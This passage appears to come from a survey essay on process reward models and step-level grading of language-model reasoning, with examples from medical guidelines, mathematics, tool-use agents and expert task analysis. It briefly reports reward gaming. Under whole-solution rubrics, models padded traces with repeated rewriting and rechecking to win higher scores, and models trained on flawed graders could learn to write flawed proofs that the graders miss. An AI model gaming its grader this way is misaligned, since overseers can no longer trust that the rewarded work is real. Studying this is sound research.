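The table compares ways of training Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on MedGUIDE. The accuracy score gives slightly more weight to questions with more options. GPT-5.4 scores adherence from 0 to 5 by comparing the model's flow with the annotated path. The published adherence scores appear to be rescaled to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
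| None beyond the original model | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate right answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitate right answers, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate right answers and annotated flows | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate both, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Answer-only training produced accurate answers, but the reasoning often departed from the guideline. Training on one annotated flow per case made the reasoning follow the guideline much more closely but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. GUIDER scored best on both measures. It also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training and scored 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence.

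Bhatt and Zitnik also trained the same model with FaithMed's method, and it scored 77.8 for accuracy and 66.9 for adherence. So training with general criteria produced much of the gain in adherence, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with answer-only training.

### Did the single route do the harm?

Almost all of the 14-point gap in accuracy between GUIDER (82.5) and the single-flow version (68.2) was there before reinforcement learning began, so the table doesn't show that insisting on one route lowers accuracy by that much. GUIDER began with the model that had learned to imitate answers, which already scored 78.0, and gained 4.5 points. The single-flow version began with the model that had learned to imitate answers and flows together, which scored 64.0, and gained 4.2.

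GUIDER's gain in adherence is much larger, at 20.4 points over its starting model. But the controller, which shares all its parameters with the policy, also learns to imitate the annotated flows throughout training. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, could come from this imitation rather than from the reward for matching several flows.

A better test is in the appendix, where Bhatt and Zitnik vary the number of candidate flows that the controller writes.

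| Candidate flows | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 82.4 | 74.1 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 74.5 |

Going from one candidate to four adds 5.4 points of accuracy and 3.3 points of adherence, which is the study's best evidence that using several flows helps. But GUIDER with one candidate still beats the single-flow version by 8.9 points, which suggests that the number of flows accounts for well under half of the 14-point gap.

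Even the 5.4 points may not measure the harm done by a single route. With one candidate, the policy has to match whatever the controller wrote, which may be poor. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one closely follows the annotated flow, and that one then gets more weight. Extra candidates could therefore help by bringing the reward closer to the annotated route rather than by allowing alternatives. To separate these explanations, someone would need to reward overlap with the annotated flow itself and keep the rest of GUIDER unchanged.

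The adherence score can't settle the matter either. GPT-5.4 compares the model's flow with the annotated path and gives full marks only if the flow captures all the path's key steps in a clinically equivalent order. The judge allows for different wording, but a valid flow from another guideline could still score badly. A method that actually accepted several routes might even score lower.

MedGUIDE is also an awkward benchmark for studying the path-answer gap. The models generated each patient to fit one path, and the right answer is the leaf at its end, so following the path correctly should give the right answer. But the options can overlap. In one example from Bhatt and Zitnik, three of the seven options are versions of palliative care. Lu and colleagues found that several options could remain after a program had followed the tree, and their rule-based method scored only 69.7% on MedGUIDE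 with Qwen3-8B. Some of the apparent conflict between adherence and accuracy may therefore come from the multiple-choice format.

### When guidelines disagree, age or do not fit

Guidelines from different countries can disagree even when they draw on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares how osteoporosis guidelines from the United States and German-speaking countries identify patients at high risk of a fracture. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-language one uses bone density, age, sex and about 50 other variables. Social and economic conditions and the writers' preferences also affect what a guideline recommends. A reward built on either guideline would teach a model to treat local choices as the standard of good reasoning.

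Shen and colleagues avoided such conflicts by using only American sources. This makes the training signal more consistent, but it doesn't help doctors in other countries. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), diagnostic thresholds, approved drugs and care pathways often vary by country, and models trained mainly on American medical text may default to American conventions.

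GUIDER's results suggest that a learned route can transfer poorly. On RealMedQA, a set of clinical questions with NICE recommendations as the reference, it averaged 1.9 out of 5, compared with 1.62 for the original model. The scoring guide describes a 2 as "weakly related". GUIDER had trained mostly on cancer cases, so the low score may be due as much to the change of subject as to the change of country.

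Guidelines also go out of date, sometimes years before the next revision. GUIDER is convenient because it answers questions without consulting a guideline, but it will keep following the old route after the guideline changes unless someone retrains it. Supplying the new text may not fix this, because models sometimes keep following what they learned in training. In a rule-based system like Lu and colleagues', someone can replace the outdated rule.

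Some patients don't fit even a current guideline. Li and colleagues note that NCCN pathways offer broad strategies rather than recommendations for individuals. Unell and colleagues list patients' preferences, the availability of drugs, hospital protocols and doctors' experience among the reasons treatment departs from guidelines. A patient may refuse chemotherapy, for example. If the answer key assumes every patient accepts the standard treatment, GUIDER gives no reward to a model that recommends something else for a good reason. MedGUIDE can't reveal this problem, because its patients exist only to illustrate a path.

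### The clinicians' case for adherence

The case for following guidelines is still strong because they protect patients from arbitrary differences between doctors and help hospitals without specialists provide good care. Unell and colleagues cite several studies that link guideline-concordant treatment with longer survival, including one of 3,976 breast cancer patients. Such links can be misleading, since frail patients may be less likely both to receive the standard treatment and to survive. The evidence is also about the treatment patients received, not the order of their doctors' reasoning, so it supports rewarding a model for recommending the guideline's treatment more directly than rewarding it for following one sequence of reasoning.

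Another reason for clinicians to want the steps is that they can check them. *CPGPrompt* (2026), which also turns guidelines into decision trees, lists transparent and auditable decisions among its aims. Bhatt and Zitnik make a similar argument for GUIDER. A doctor who sees that a model placed a patient on the "poor performance status" branch, meaning too ill for some treatments, can compare that judgement with the patient's record. This is harder if every model describes its reasoning in its own terms.

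Some steps also protect the patient directly. A model that recommends a suitable antibiotic without checking for an allergy may be right about this patient but harm the next one. Graders have trouble catching omissions like this. Even after training on examples from MedPRMBench, the best PRM that Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested missed about a third of the missing safety checks and nearly half of the skipped prerequisites. A grader can reasonably require the allergy check and still let the model choose its other steps.

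## Can steps be graded without a prescribed route?

Several kinds of system now grade steps without a prescribed route. Something still has to decide what a good step is, and that is usually another model, which may finish the partial solution, judge it, or write the grading criteria. GUIDER's sampled flows allowed more variation in the route, but it still gave credit through one annotated flow. The methods below mostly drop the annotated flow, though they often still favor certain routes in other ways.

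### Can a model finish from here?

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the rollout labels that Math-Shepherd made popular. The soft score is the share of completions that end in the correct answer. The hard score is 1 if at least one completion does so, and 0 otherwise.

Neither score refers to a route, but the soft score can still favor routes the completing model has practiced. Suppose the model has seen thousands of solutions that start by calling the unknown x, and very few that start like Route B. In this invented example, it reaches 14 in 7 of 8 completions from the opening of Route A and in 2 of 8 from the opening of Route B, so the soft scores are 0.875 and 0.25. Both openings are valid, and Route B scores lower only because the model has had less practice with it.

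Route B does better under the hard score, which gives both openings a 1. If the model's true success rate from Route B is one in four, all eight completions will fail only about 10% of the time. But the hard score also makes mistakes more likely to pass. If the model repairs a false line just one time in ten, the line will still pass 57% of the time, because at least one of the eight completions will succeed.

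Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completing models with the human labels in PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, depending on the model. Size didn't help much, as a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. To reduce the errors, they had a judge model read each successful completion. A completion no longer counted in a step's favour if it got the right answer by revising that step. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, agreement rose to between 66.9% and 71.0%.

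This correction catches false steps that would have passed, but it doesn't help sound steps that fail, such as the opening of Route B. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a failed completion isn't evidence that an earlier step was wrong, so it gives the judge no basis for a correction. For these cases they use the PRM they are training. Where its score differs sharply from the label, they replace the label with the score and train again. The PRM's average on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 with both kinds of correction. The second kind may not help Route B much if the PRM has rarely seen anything like it.

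### Rewarding progress instead

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding the change in the chance of success, measured with a separate model called the prover. If V_t is the share of the prover's completions that succeed from step t, the reward is

progress_t = V_t − V_(t−1).

The next table continues the invented example. The prover solves the problem from scratch 5 times in 8.

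| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate from the problem alone | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Success rate after the first line | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Success rate after the last line | 1 | 1 |
| Progress reward for the first line | +0.25 | −0.375 |
| Progress reward for all later lines | +0.125 | +0.75 |
| Total | +0.375 | +0.375 |

The totals are equal because the intermediate success rates cancel out. Route B loses marks for its unfamiliar opening and regains them later as the prover's success rate rises. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1999 theorem showing that adding differences of this kind to a reward doesn't change which policy is best. But the theorem only describes the result of ideal training. A real model might stop using Route B because of the early penalty before it has learned to finish it.

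The prover also has to be neither too strong nor too weak. If it can finish the solution from every point, or from none, nearly every step earns zero.

Zhang and colleagues use a related reward without a separate prover. Their PRM estimates h_t, the probability that step t is where the solution goes wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is

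S_t = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_t),

and the reward for the step is log S_t − log S_(t−1), which simplifies to log(1 − h_t). They used the PRM to choose among 128 solutions from a three-billion-parameter model, and it picked a correct one for 56.6% of 500 MATH problems. An ordinary PRM trained on the same data managed 54.6%, and taking the most common answer 44.8%. With only eight solutions to choose from, the ordinary PRM was slightly ahead (54.2% against 53.0%).

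Under this formula, S_t never rises, so Route B can't recover from a low score at the start. If the PRM assigns a 50% chance that the first line is wrong, the whole solution can score at most 0.5, however convincing the later lines are. Zhang and colleagues trained the PRM on Math-Shepherd's data, so a completing model again influenced which openings are rated as likely wrong.

### Looking for broken steps

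A judge can instead check whether each step has what it needs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* gives an example in which a user wants to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus any extra cars needed to give each boy the same number. In its plan, GPT-5 calculated how many extra cars to buy but then priced only the ones in the picture. The judge can see this fault without an expert's plan, because the pricing step leaves out an earlier result that it depends on.

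Under the benchmark's instructions, a plan fails for a logic error if it lacks a prerequisite, uses a result that isn't available yet, or argues in a circle. The judge still sees a reference plan, which the instructions describe as one possible solution.

As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 92.6% of the 54 valid plans that differed from the reference and 98.1% of the 213 valid plans that followed it. It wrongly failed four plans in each group. This comparison is fairer than one with its average for all 720 plans, which is close to 92.6% but includes bad plans. Gemini may penalize plans for being different, though the numbers are too small to be sure. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 96.3% agreement on the plans that differed and 90.1% on those that followed the reference.

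Gemini 3 Pro became less accurate when the reference was removed. Its overall agreement fell from 92.2% to 80.8%, and it passed more bad plans and failed more good ones. So a reference can help even a judge that is instructed not to enforce it, which makes grading without one harder to recommend for these tasks.

Two of the instructions for grading single steps can also conflict. The judge should not penalise valid alternatives, but it should also follow the rule "If there is any doubt, mark it as an error". A judge is more likely to be unsure about a step it has rarely seen, so it may mark valid but unusual steps as errors.

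It isn't always obvious what a step needs, either. In another of the benchmark's examples, an agent has to compare scientists' old predictions about AI, such as "5-15 years". It first planned to use a tool to turn these phrases into numbers. After reflection, it skipped the tool and entered numbers itself, which the benchmark counted as a logic error. The verdict was fair because some of the numbers had no basis in the sources. But the explanation calls the tool "mandatory", and by that reasoning an agent that correctly took 10 as the midpoint of "5-15 years" would also fail.

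Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, do without a reference altogether. Their framework, TRACE, keeps an "evidence bank" for an agent that uses tools. After every tool call, the software records the tool, the input and the output. A judge model then checks whether the agent's next thought follows from the evidence collected so far. When the agent has finished, the judge picks out the evidence that the answer needed, and

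efficiency = (pieces of evidence needed) / (pieces of evidence collected).

An agent that made eight calls and needed six of them scores 0.75. If a tool fails, the judge also checks whether the agent tries a sensible alternative.

To test TRACE, the researchers produced several valid versions of each human-written solution to a set of tool-use tasks, taking account of which steps depend on which, and then planted errors. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the evidence bank raised accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps from 55.7% to 70.5%, and at spotting unsupported thoughts from 89.6% to 93.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 94.6% for unnecessary steps and from 89.7% to 95.2% for unsupported thoughts. Many of the valid versions seem to be the same steps in a different order, so the test probably measures tolerance for reordering more than tolerance for new methods.

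TRACE lets an agent call its tools in any workable order, but its definitions still favour some ways of working over others. An agent that relies on something it already knows loses marks for hallucination even if it is right, because Kim and colleagues want to measure tool use. A second search to confirm the first would presumably count as waste if the answer follows from just one of them.

Judges that look for broken steps may also need new instructions for each subject. Liu and colleagues found that no step reward helped in their work on deductive reasoning, and that even plausible rewards were highly task-specific, differing substantially between linear algebra and logical inference.

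### Criteria tied to particular steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* describes a system in which GPT-5 writes the criteria for each problem. GPT-5 attempts the problem several times, and the system uses the answer key to sort the attempts into successes and failures. GPT-5 then compares the two groups and lists what made the difference. Some criteria reward standard good practice, some penalise known mistakes, and others give a bonus for extras such as an alternative solution or a cross-check. During training, a judge model links each criterion to one step of the trace and decides whether the criterion applies.

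The team's diagnostic sample shows why steps need grading. Of 388 solutions with the right answer, half contained at least one step that a judge considered wrong. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the step-linked criteria averaged 3.57 points higher accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained with one rubric score for the whole solution. On AIME 2025, an American competition, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

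None of this requires a fixed route, and the bonus could even encourage variety. But the criteria come from GPT-5's own attempts, and if it never tried a method, those attempts can't show what a good solution by that method looks like.

The system also compares step 3 of one attempt with step 3 of the others, which is a problem when different routes do different work in that step. Suppose four attempts at the fraction problem are all correct, three by Route A and one by Route B. Setting up the equation earns 0.2, and Route A does this in step 3 but Route B does it in step 2. If the judge links Route B's step 3 only to a mistake that it avoids, that step earns 0. The average for step 3 is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so Route B's step 3 gets an adjusted score of −1.73.

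The line is correct but loses credit because the same work appeared one line earlier, and line 2 may gain a similar amount for the same reason. The researchers can't simply drop the comparison, because training collapsed without it.

### Letting a proof checker decide

A formal proof checker accepts any argument in which every step follows from what came before. Lean, a widely used checker, would accept both Route A and Route B if someone wrote the problem and each argument in its formal language.

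That translation can require more detail than a teacher would. Line 4 of Route A multiplies both sides by 3x − 7, which is valid only if 3x − 7 isn't zero. A teacher would take this for granted, because a fraction equal to 2/5 can't have a zero denominator. Without a proof of it, the line would fail in Lean even though the mathematics is sound.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. A model writes each step in both prose and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Every step before the first Lean failure counts as correct, and every step from there on counts as incorrect. A second model call tries once to repair syntax errors and sorts the other failures into mathematical errors and translation problems. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human marking.

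The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model to grade prose proofs without Lean. It labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 new proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels and 48.2% before training. The test proofs came from the same process as the new training data, which gave the Lean-trained grader an advantage. It also did better on three outside tests. But on ProcessBench, where people had marked the steps, the grader trained on human labels scored higher, 83.0 to 74.9.

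A more serious worry is that Lean often rejects a step when the mathematics is fine. The team had Claude Opus 5 review rejected steps without seeing their labels. In the classes that the second model call had attributed to translation, Opus judged between 77% and 93% of the steps sound, and the team removed those proofs. But in each of the two most common classes of supposed mathematical error, Opus judged 13 of 30 steps sound, and those classes stayed in the training data. So a fair number of the steps labelled wrong are probably right.

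Nobody tested whether this happens more often with unusual methods. It plausibly does, because a proof that uses results missing from Lean's library takes more work to translate.

Lean checks only whether the formal version is valid. In LeanPRM, language models decide whether the formal version matches the prose and whether a failure is mathematical. The people who wrote the formal theorem decided what counts as solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues mention a similar system, FOVER, that takes its labels from other formal tools. All such systems need a task that someone can state formally, which rules out most of a doctor's reasoning about a patient.

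### Judging the whole proof

A capable model can also read a whole proof and decide whether it works, without a list of expected steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to do this and used its verdicts to train a proof writer. *ProofVerifier* (2026) likewise checks proofs in ordinary language.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how well general-purpose models grade proofs without a marking scheme. They gave each model a problem of International Mathematical Olympiad standard and a proof, then compared its verdict with the official grade, which they treated as either fully correct or not. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, so a grader that always gives the same verdict gets 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.2% and Claude Opus 5 81.8%. The small grader trained on Lean labels reached 66.4%, and the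 one trained on PRM800K 57.0%.

These are good results for graders that had no route to follow, but graders this accurate can still pass many flawed proofs. Only about 30% of the proofs in this test were fully correct. If a grader is right 85% of the time on both correct and flawed proofs, about 29% of the proofs it passes will be flawed. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to write the kind of flawed proof that the grader misses.

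Using several graders may not solve this. On the 200 proofs with Lean labels, four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26. Some of these may be mistakes in the labels, given what the review of rejected steps found, but a vote among the four would repeat any mistakes that are the models' own.

Even without a prescribed route, a grader needs a standard for how much an argument must spell out. Under LeanPRM's labels, a true statement can fail because it lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The same line can therefore pass one grader and fail the other, although neither requires a particular route. Such disputes are even harder to settle when people find the proof hard to read.

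### Preferences that PRMs pick up

A trained PRM can have biases that nobody wrote into its instructions. The best documented is a tendency to mark wrong steps as correct when they look plausible. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for several graders on PRMBench, a test of error detection.

| Grader | Correct steps it passes | Wrong steps it passes |
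|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

The researchers blame this partly on the training data. Most of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM that tends to pass everything will be right most of the time. GenPRM-7B, by contrast, marks nearly half the correct steps as wrong.

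Agrawal and colleagues prove that wrongly passed solutions limit what selection can achieve. Suppose a share p of the candidate solutions is correct, and the reward model passes every correct solution but also a share α of the incorrect ones. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of selecting a correct solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If 30% of the candidates are correct and the reward model passes 69% of the incorrect ones, accuracy can't exceed 38%, however many candidates there are. Rejecting correct solutions only slows the search, because another correct one will turn up eventually.

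This asymmetry is less reassuring when a problem has several valid solution methods, because the proof assumes that the reward model's mistakes don't depend on the method used. If a PRM regularly marks one valid method as wrong, reinforcement learning may still eliminate that method.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to rank a correct next step above an incorrect one. To get more incorrect steps, they take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong continuation at an earlier point. This expands the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

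But the method also trains the PRM to favor a particular order and pace. The researchers acknowledge that the later step may be true, but count it as wrong because it comes too early. In Route A, going straight from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to x = 14 would be an example of a bad step, although many people could do it in their heads. The PRM would also learn to accept two independent calculations only in their original order. The model that wrote the training solutions therefore determines which order counts as right.

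PRMs may prefer familiar patterns of reasoning, though the evidence for this is weaker. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, and had each choose among a model's answers in its own subject. They then measured how similarly the chosen mathematics answers and the chosen code activated the weights of a reference model. The similarity score was 30.95, compared with 26.75 without selection. The researchers conclude that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns.

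The data don't fully support that conclusion. Both PRMs started from the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, so they may simply share its preferences. The study also didn't test whether either PRM marks down valid but unfamiliar solutions, which is what matters for Route B.

The way Chen and colleagues prepared some of their mathematics data suggests how such a bias could arise. They kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. This removes many bad labels, but it could also remove unusual steps that some of the models misjudge, leaving fewer of them in a PRM's training data.

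Length is another source of bias, and Zheng and colleagues describe a method, CoLD, designed to reduce its effect on PRM scores. Such biases may be hardest to correct in a PRM like the label-free one from Gadetsky and colleagues, which learns from a language model's own judgement. If the language model consistently misses a certain kind of error, nothing else in the training data will reveal it.

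### Traces that correct themselves

Self-correction causes trouble for nearly all these graders. Suppose a model following Route A writes 5x = 6x − 7, then corrects it to 5x = 6x − 14 and gets 14. A rollout grader may pass the false line, because the completing model can make the same correction. LeanPRM's labelling rule would fail every line after the slip, including the correct ones. The formula from Zhang and colleagues has a similar effect, since it assumes that a solution stays wrong after its first error.

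Rubrics can have the opposite problem and reward correction too much. Under the older method, which gives each solution a single rubric score, 48.1% of one model's attempts at AIME 2025 kept rewriting and rechecking their steps, often without finishing, apparently because visible effort had earned it higher scores. Linking the criteria to steps reduced the share to 26.5%. Chen and colleagues also show a correct solution in which a PRM gave higher scores to passages where the model rethinks its work, though this is only one example.

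The judge that Xie and colleagues added to rollout grading addresses part of this problem. If a later step revises the slip, the slip gets no credit for the right answer that follows. Jia and colleagues outline a more general approach, in which the grader treats the reasoning as a graph of linked statements that later steps can add to, change or delete. A correction would then delete the slip, and the grader could judge the remaining statements. But the grader has to work out which earlier line a correction replaces. This is easy when the model writes "wait, 2 × 7 is 14", but much harder when it carries on from the right equation without comment.

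## How could anyone show that a decomposition is right?

Five tests can help show whether a decomposition is right, though a decomposition that passes all five may not be the only good one. The expert's four-step list for the fraction problem, which runs from naming the numerator to solving the equation, can be tested this way. The first two tests are whether other experts agree with the list and whether they solve the problem that way themselves. The next two are whether marks for the steps predict right answers and whether they help a model learn. The last is whether a correct solution keeps its marks when someone rewords it or takes Route B.

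| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: do independent experts give the same marks? | Graders can apply the criteria consistently | Whether they share a habit or a mistake |
| Expert practice: do experts really take these steps? | The list describes how some experts work | Whether other ways work as well |
| Prediction: do step scores predict outcomes? | The scores contain information about success | Whether the steps are necessary |
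| Training: does a model learn more from the step scores? | The steps are useful to that model under that training method | Whether different steps would help as much |
| Rewriting: does a valid solution keep its score in another form? | The grader tolerates the changes that someone tried | Whether it tolerates other routes |

### Do independent experts agree?

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that DeepMind's researchers used, has a simple formula:

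κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of steps on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. Kappa is negative if the graders agree less often than they would by chance.

An audit in *PRO-Step* shows how the calculation works. QwQ-32B had marked each step of the search system's traces good or bad, and Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked 500 of the steps under the same criteria. The two models agreed on 402 of the 499 steps with valid labels, or 80.6%. QwQ-32B marked 274 of these steps good, and Opus marked 255 good. If each had assigned marks at random at those rates, both would have marked a step good 28.1% of the time and bad 22.0% of the time, so p_e is 0.501. Kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501), or 0.61.

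The formula also explains why DeepMind's annotators had a low kappa. They passed so many traces that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

The overall figure for *PRO-Step* hides large differences between kinds of step.

| Kind of step | Steps checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Intermediate reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

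The models agreed on 28 of the 50 reasoning steps, and chance alone would have given about 25. With so few steps, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.4. Answer steps were probably easier to mark because the marking instructions included the right answer.

The team says the figure is low because judging whether a passage of thinking adds "new useful information" is subjective. It also notes that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. They are even rarer in the training data, at 547 of 109,664 steps. But the system seems to write most of its thinking together with a search query, and the pair counts as one search step, so the labels cover more reasoning than those 547 steps. In mathematics, by contrast, nearly every step is reasoning.

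This audit compared two language models, which may have learned similar habits from similar text, so it is weak evidence about whether experts would agree. The team's manual check is closer to what the agreement test requires, but the checkers belonged to the team that wrote the criteria, and outside experts might have interpreted those criteria differently.

People also checked the labels in a study of software testing. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find an input that makes a faulty program fail and to state the correct output for that input. Their prompt divides the reasoning into three stages: analyse the bug, design a test, and predict the output. The team inspected 450 step labels on 150 examples held out of the PRM's training and corrected 46 of the labels (10.2%).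 The trained PRM matched the corrected labels on 77.1% of steps.

The 10.2% may underestimate disagreement. The checkers started from existing labels and changed the ones they found inconsistent, and people tend to leave a plausible label alone. The checkers might have disagreed more often if they had marked the steps without seeing any labels. The audit also took the three stages for granted, so a checker could notice that someone had mislabelled the test-design stage, but not that a different set of stages would have been better.

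ProcessBench, which uses people's marks as the standard, has similar limits. In the LeanPRM study, the grader trained on human labels did better on it than the Lean-trained one, but part of the gap may come from their different rules about missing justifications. So a high score on ProcessBench shows that a grader has learned its annotators' standard, not that the standard is right.

### Removing the disagreements first

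Researchers often remove contested cases before they measure anything, which inflates the agreement they later find. The eight experts who assembled STEPSTEM, the benchmark in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, excluded problems on which they could not reach a stable consensus or write a solution with checkable steps. They also excluded problems they agreed needed no explicit intermediate reasoning.

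These are sensible rules for building a benchmark, since nobody can mark a trace fairly against a reference that experts dispute. But they make any later agreement partly circular. Suppose 100 problems have the same number of steps each, and experts agree on 95% of the steps in 60 of them and 55% in the other 40. Overall agreement is 79%. Dropping the 40 contested problems raises it to 95%, although the experts agree no more than before. When STEPSTEM's automatic scores rise and fall with experts' scores, that is evidence about problems with a settled solution, but very little evidence about the kind the filter removed, where the choice of steps is most in doubt.

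Gan and colleagues filtered their training data even more heavily. They labelled each step twice, once from rollouts and once with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge, and kept a trace only if the two labels matched at every step. This left 23,100 of 55,200 traces, or 42%. With three steps in a trace, labels that matched on about 75% of steps would produce that share if the mismatches fell at random. The labels matched on 100% of steps in the remaining data because the filter had removed every trace with a mismatch.

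The filter probably removed many bad labels but, like the one Chen and colleagues used, it may also have removed unusual but sound steps. Experts could mark a random sample of the discarded traces to find out. Similarly, a benchmark's designers could publish the contested problems as a separate set, with every expert's marks, and report agreement with and without them.

### Do experts know which steps they take?

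Experts often can't list all the steps they take, because with practice they come to perform parts of a task without conscious attention and then forget to mention them. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly structured interviews, for recovering what they leave out. The interviewer takes the expert through the task and asks what they looked for, what they decided and what would have made them act differently.

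Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, tried this with three surgeons who taught colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers filmed each surgeon teaching the procedure to a junior doctor and told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure from memory and added anything they had left out. An interviewer then went through the recordings and asked probing questions. From the interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and a list of the decisions a surgeon has to make, such as how hard it is safe to push and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. They then checked how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

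| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, yet each left out more than half of the decisions. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but this hardly affects the result.

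A later study of an emergency operation produced similar results. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, which opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and compiled a "gold standard" list of 46 items. On average, the teachers left out 73% of the decisions (3.6 of 5) and 51% of the actions (14 of 27). When interviewed themselves, the teachers described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% after prompting.

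Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that research in various fields suggests experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. The surgeons' percentages probably don't apply to mathematics, where the working is already on paper and a reader can spot a gap. They are more worrying for medical reasoning or the work of software agents, where much of the skill is in noticing things. If an expert's list of steps leaves out a check that the expert makes without thinking, a grader using the list may treat that check as padding when a model writes it out.

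These studies compared what surgeons said with a list and had no control group. The lists also have weaknesses. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no established standard for colonoscopy, that their list came from the same three surgeons, and that other experts might have produced a different one. They also had only one interviewer, so they couldn't check whether another would have drawn out the same steps.

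When an expert's account leaves out a step on the list, the expert may have forgotten to mention it or may not take that step at all. After prompting, the cricothyrotomy teachers still described only about two-thirds of the list. The study treats the rest as omissions, but a list compiled from several surgeons may include steps that some of them skip for good reason. It could even describe a procedure that none of them follows from start to finish.

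*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* draws on interviews with anaesthesiologists about simulated emergencies. Across the 64 transcripts analysed, the anaesthesiologists differed in how they interpreted and managed the same case. Better interviews would therefore give a fuller account of each expert's route, but not necessarily one route for everybody.

Time is another obstacle. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis took about 30 hours. That may be worthwhile for a clinical guideline that will inform thousands of decisions, but hardly for each problem in a benchmark.

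### Do step scores predict outcomes?

If the steps in a decomposition matter, solutions that score well on them should reach the right answer more often. This is true on STEPSTEM when solutions from the same model are compared. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's reasoning averaged 81.4 out of 100 when its answer was right and 64.7 when it was wrong. The pattern also holds for other models, and *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* treats it as evidence that the scores measure reasoning quality.

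The pattern doesn't hold in some comparisons between models. Janus-Pro answered 0.4% of the text-answer problems correctly and averaged 41.0 for reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38.3% correctly and averaged 38.1. Gemini lost marks because it can't draw the pictures that the references require. So these reasoning scores can help separate one model's good attempts from its bad ones but still be a poor guide to which model reasons better.

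A stricter version of the test is whether step scores help choose among solutions. *PRO-Step* sampled 128 traces for each question and chose an answer by vote, weighting each trace by its lowest step score. On three sets of questions, the chosen answers overlapped more with the correct ones, on average, than those chosen by an unweighted vote.

| Question set | Unweighted vote | Weighted by the team's PRM | Weighted by VersaPRM |
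|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.9 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| HotpotQA | 54.6 | 59.5 | 53.9 |
| PopQA | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

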